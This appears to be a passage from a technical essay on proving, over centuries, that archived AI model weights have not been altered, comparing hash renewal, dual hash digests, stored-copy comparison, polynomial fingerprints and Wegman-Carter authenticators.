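In 2046, the archive needs to hash all 140 gigabytes of weights with the newer function, even though hashing only the 32-byte digest from 2026 would be much less work. Suppose somebody learns to find second preimages for SHA-256 in 2080. They could alter the weights and adjust the file until it had the SHA-256 digest from 2026. If the archive had hashed only that digest in 2046, its record would still confirm that the digest was genuine, and the altered file would match it. The altered file would fail a check against a 2046 hash of the whole file.

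Haber and Stornetta made this mistake in their 1991 paper by proposing to renew only the certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected it a year later, writing that the shortcut fails if somebody finds a way to compute collisions. Their warning is stricter than necessary for a digest reliably dated before the collision attack, because only a second preimage could match that digest.

An archive may still be able to renew a record after the first collisions appear. Nobody appears to have published a practical second preimage for MD5, so an archive that can prove it recorded a file's MD5 digest in 1995 could still renew the record today, assuming nobody secretly had a collision attack then. But it would be unwise to count on second preimages coming later than collisions, because the attack on two-pass Snefru produced both at the same time.

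### Fifty renewals in a thousand years

An archive that renews its records every 20 years renews them 50 times in 1,000 years, and one failure can break the chain. If each renewal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chain survives with probability p^50. The last column assumes that three archives keep separate chains and fail independently.

| Reliability of each renewal | One chain survives | At least one of three survives |
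|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 21% |
| 99% | 61% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99.99% |

A single chain would have a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years only if no more than about one in 5,000 renewals failed. Nobody knows how reliable renewal is in practice. The idea dates from 1991, so even an archive that adopted it immediately would have completed only one 20-year renewal by now. The slow replacement of MD5 and SHA-1 suggests that 99% would be hard to achieve without someone enforcing the timetable.

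The figures for three archives are optimistic, because one war or one advance in cryptanalysis could affect all three archives. If an attacker forged one chain instead of destroying it, an examiner would also have to work out which archives held genuine chains.

Renewing less often would leave fewer chances to fail. If each renewal were 99% reliable, a chain renewed 20 times, once every 50 years, would have an 82% chance of surviving. But the archive would then rely on each hash function for longer.

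Changing hash functions on a fixed timetable does not by itself reduce the risk from cryptanalysis. The record of past hash functions gives about one practical second-preimage break per 305 function-years, though this estimate depends on Snefru alone. If every function had this constant risk, an archive would have a 3.8% chance of getting through 1,000 years without a break in the function it was using, whether it kept one function throughout or changed functions every 20 years and ignored all news in between. If new functions are riskier than old ones, frequent changes could increase the risk.

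Renewal helps because cryptanalysts usually publish weaker attacks first, which gives archives time to react. An archive should therefore follow the research and renew early if necessary.

### Secret breaks, lost files and false dates

An archive can't react to an attack that nobody has published. Suppose somebody secretly learned to find second preimages for SHA-256 in 2040 and replaced the archive's copy of the weights. In 2046 the altered file would still match the old digest, so the archive would renew the proof. The chain of proofs would appear valid from then on, even though the weights had changed.

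Gondrom and colleagues warn that people may find out only later that an algorithm had become weak. They recommend keeping at least two separate records of each file, each with a different hash function, time-stamping authority and signature algorithm. Somebody who steals one authority's key can forge only that authority's time-stamps, but a break in a common signature algorithm would affect many authorities at once.

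A public break may also leave little time to respond. Google gave certificate authorities 102 days to stop using P-256 keys. A computer that hashes 140 gigabytes in four minutes would need about 20 days to rehash a petabyte, which is manageable. But an archive might take much longer to find and read old storage media.

Renewal requires the original weights file. If an archive has only the digest, it cannot prove anything more about the weights once the old hash function is broken. An archive also has to keep the certificates and other data needed to check each old time-stamp.

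If a company encrypts its archived weights to keep them secret, a record of the encrypted file covers only those exact bits, so the company cannot switch to a stronger cipher without losing the proof. Gondrom and colleagues suggest that a notary might vouch for the conversion. They also warn that a different key or algorithm might decrypt the same file to something else, so the record should establish which key and algorithm the owner used.

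If attackers can forge dates, they don't have to match the old digest. In 2090 they could alter the weights, hash them with SHA-256 and present the result as a record from 2026. If signature schemes from the 2020s have failed by then, the signature would not expose the fraud, but a final digest preserved on newspaper microfilm still could. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that their scheme needed both a secure hash function and certain hash values that remained reliably available.

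### Using two hash functions at once

An archive can guard against one hash function suddenly failing by recording two digests of each file, for example with SHA-256 and SHA3-256. A different file passes the check only if it matches both digests, so the record remains valid as long as at least one of the functions is secure. The slides *Generic Attacks on Hash Combiners* call this robustness and distinguish it from amplification, which would make the pair stronger than either function alone.

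The archive has to calculate both the SHA-256 and the SHA3-256 digest from the file itself. If it hashed the SHA-256 digest with SHA3-256 and kept only the result, any two files that collided under SHA-256 would also have the same final digest.

Two 256-bit digests side by side are much easier to attack than one 512-bit digest, which would take about 2^256 evaluations with a birthday search. Joux showed this in 2004 in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*. As in the attack on MD5 and SHA-1 together, the attacker finds t collisions in a row under the first function. This gives 2^t files with the same digest, called a multicollision, for t times the work of finding two such files. The attacker then hashes these files with the second function until two of them match. The attack works whatever the design of the second function, even if it is ideal. Hoch and Shamir, in *Breaking the ICE*,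 extended the method to functions that use each block of the file more than once.

Versions of TLS up to 1.1 joined an MD5 digest to a SHA-1 digest, which gave 288 bits. An ideal function with digests of that length would require about 2^144 evaluations for a collision. With Leurent and Peyrin's identical-prefix attack, the 64 SHA-1 collisions that Joux's method needs take

64 × 2^61.2 = 2^67.2

evaluations. Hashing the files with MD5 adds at most 2^64 evaluations, so the total is about 2^67. Bhargavan and Leurent, in *Transcript Collision Attacks*, gave the same figure. Adding MD5 to SHA-1 therefore makes a collision only about 64 times harder to find.

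If neither SHA-256 nor SHA3-256 has a weakness, the attack would require finding 128 SHA-256 collisions at 2^128 evaluations each, or 2^135 in all. Joux found a similar result for second preimages, where matching both digests would take about 2^257 evaluations instead of 2^512. Adding a third 256-bit function would raise the work for a collision to about 2^144 at most.

These numbers are already far out of reach, so an archive gains little from amplification, but robustness is still valuable. Longer digests also help if both functions fail, because Joux's attack ends with a brute-force search under the second function, which takes 2^64 evaluations for MD5 but 2^128 for SHA3-256. Joux's method would therefore be impractical against SHA-256 and SHA3-256 together, even if researchers found practical collision attacks on each. An attacker would have to merge the two attacks into one. Joux left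 open whether this is possible in general, and thought it safer to assume that a pair is no stronger than the stronger of its two functions.

For an archive that renews every 20 years, using two hash functions instead of one raises the chance of always having at least one unbroken function over 50 periods from 3.8% to 82%. This estimate assumes that practical second-preimage breaks continue at their past rate, which gives about a 0.4% chance that both functions fail within the same 20-year period. If the archive replaced each broken function within a year, its chance over the 50 periods would be about 98%.

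These estimates assume that breaks are public and independent, so the two functions should have very different designs.

### Comparing stored copies

Comparing two copies of the file bit by bit avoids the unproved assumption that digests always rely on, however many hash functions an archive uses. Haber and Stornetta considered this option first, calling it a "digital safety-deposit box". A service keeps a copy of the document with the date it arrived, and anyone who doubts the owner's version can compare the two.

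They objected that the service could read the document, that large files were expensive to send and store, that the service might lose or damage its copy, and that it might collude with the owner. Sending and storing large files is much less of a problem today. Sending 140 gigabytes over a gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes. But secrecy is a serious obstacle for a company that doesn't publish its weights, because whoever holds a copy could run the model or let somebody steal the weights.

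Bit-by-bit comparison detects every difference between copies, but it does not show which copy is the original. If rival institutions each kept a copy, an attacker would have to alter all of them to avoid detection, or most of them to put the altered version in the majority. Over centuries, the method works only if an unaltered copy survives and people can identify it.

### Random fingerprints

Two institutions can compare their copies of a file without sending the whole file if they accept a tiny chance of error. Tessaro's *Randomized Algorithms II* explains the standard method. Each institution splits its copy into numbers and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial, then both evaluate their polynomials at the same random point. If the copies are identical, the results always agree.

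Suppose one file consists of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and the other of 0, 1, 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 7. The polynomials are 1 + 2x + 3x² and x + 2x², so their difference is 1 + x + x². This is zero at x = 2 and x = 4, where the two files give the same result, and nonzero at the other five points. A check at a random point therefore misses the difference with probability 2/7.

A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. The polynomials for two different files can therefore agree at no more than d points, whatever an attacker has done to the files. This is a theorem, so more computing power or a better algorithm can't improve the attacker's chances.

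For large files, the institutions use a finite field with 2^128 elements, a system of numbers in which each element fits into 128 bits and every number except zero has an inverse. A 140-gigabyte file then has 8.75 billion coefficients, or about 2^33. The chance of missing a difference is at most about

2^33 / 2^128 = 2^-95,

or one in 4 × 10^28. One institution sends the random point and the other replies with its result, so they exchange only 32 bytes.

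Both files must be fixed before anyone chooses the point. LibreTexts' *Carter Wegman MACs* states this condition for the whole class of functions to which the polynomial method belongs. An attacker who knew the point could change any weights and then calculate one replacement coefficient, the size of eight 16-bit weights, to restore the result. This makes a published fingerprint as easy to defeat as a CRC. Two institutions can use random fingerprints to compare copies that both still exist, but they can't publish a fingerprint in 2026 for others to check in 2126.

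A correct reply also shows only that the sender had access to the right file. A dishonest company could keep the original weights to answer such questions while giving its customers a different model.

### Authentication with a secret key

A fingerprint can protect a file over time if the point stays secret. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter developed this approach in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). Bernstein (2003), in *Protecting Communications Against Forgery*, gives a simple version. An evaluator who has tested a model chooses two random 128-bit secrets, p and k, and calculates

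a = m(p) + k,

where m is the polynomial for the file, with a constant term of zero. The evaluator can publish the result, a, which Bernstein calls an authenticator. To check the file later, they repeat the calculation with the same secrets.

The authenticator reveals nothing about p to someone who knows the file, because for every possible p there is exactly one k that gives the same a. To forge a match, an attacker has to find a different file that gives the right result at p without knowing anything about p. For a 140-gigabyte file, the chance of success is again at most about 2^-95 per attempt. Bernstein imagines a forger who makes a billion attempts a second for a million years. With a file this size, that forger would have at most about one chance in a million of succeeding.

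The method also protects against a dishonest maker who prepares two models in advance. The maker doesn't know the evaluator's secrets, so can't design the two models to give the same authenticator.

The evaluator can reuse p but needs a new k for each file. If two files shared both p and k, an attacker could subtract their authenticators to cancel k, which would leave an equation for p. Authenticating n files therefore requires 128(n + 1) secret bits, or about 16 kilobytes for a thousand models. Bernstein also describes how to generate these bits from one short secret with MD5, but then security again depends on an unproved assumption.

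The holders must keep the secrets for as long as anyone wants to check the file. If they lose them, the authenticator is useless, and a thief who leaves no trace can alter the weights undetected. Over 1,000 years, the secrets might pass through dozens of people, any of whom could forge a match.

The holder can't prove anything to outsiders either. Revealing p and k doesn't help, because a dishonest holder could choose any p for an altered file and calculate a k to fit the published authenticator. Several institutions could each keep its own secrets and publish an authenticator. A forger would then have to obtain every institution's secrets to deceive them all, but outsiders would still have to trust the institutions' reports.

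### What each method has to trust

No method avoids trust altogether. All those in the table need the original file or a copy of it to survive.

| Method | Unproved mathematics | Institutions | Secrets | What else must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digest | The function stays secure until the check | Somebody protects the digest from replacement | None | The digest |
| Two digests | At least one function stays secure | Somebody protects both digests | None | Both digests |
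| Renewal | Each function stays secure until the next renewal | Archives renew in time and record true dates | Signing keys, unless dates rest on public records | Every old record |
| Bit-by-bit comparison | None | Somebody keeps an unaltered copy | None | A second copy |
| Random fingerprint | None | Somebody keeps an unaltered copy and answers honestly | The point, until both files are fixed | A second copy |
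| Wegman-Carter authentication | None | The holders of the secrets don't misuse them | 256 bits for one file | The authenticator |

An archive can use several of these methods together with little extra effort. Suppose an evaluator records SHA-256 and SHA3-256 digests in 2026 and also keeps a secret authenticator. If both hash functions failed suddenly in 2045, a year before the planned renewal, the evaluator's successors could still use the authenticator to check the weights and then record a digest made with a new hash function. Outsiders would have to trust the successors about that one check, unless another institution had kept its own copy or authenticator and reached the same result.
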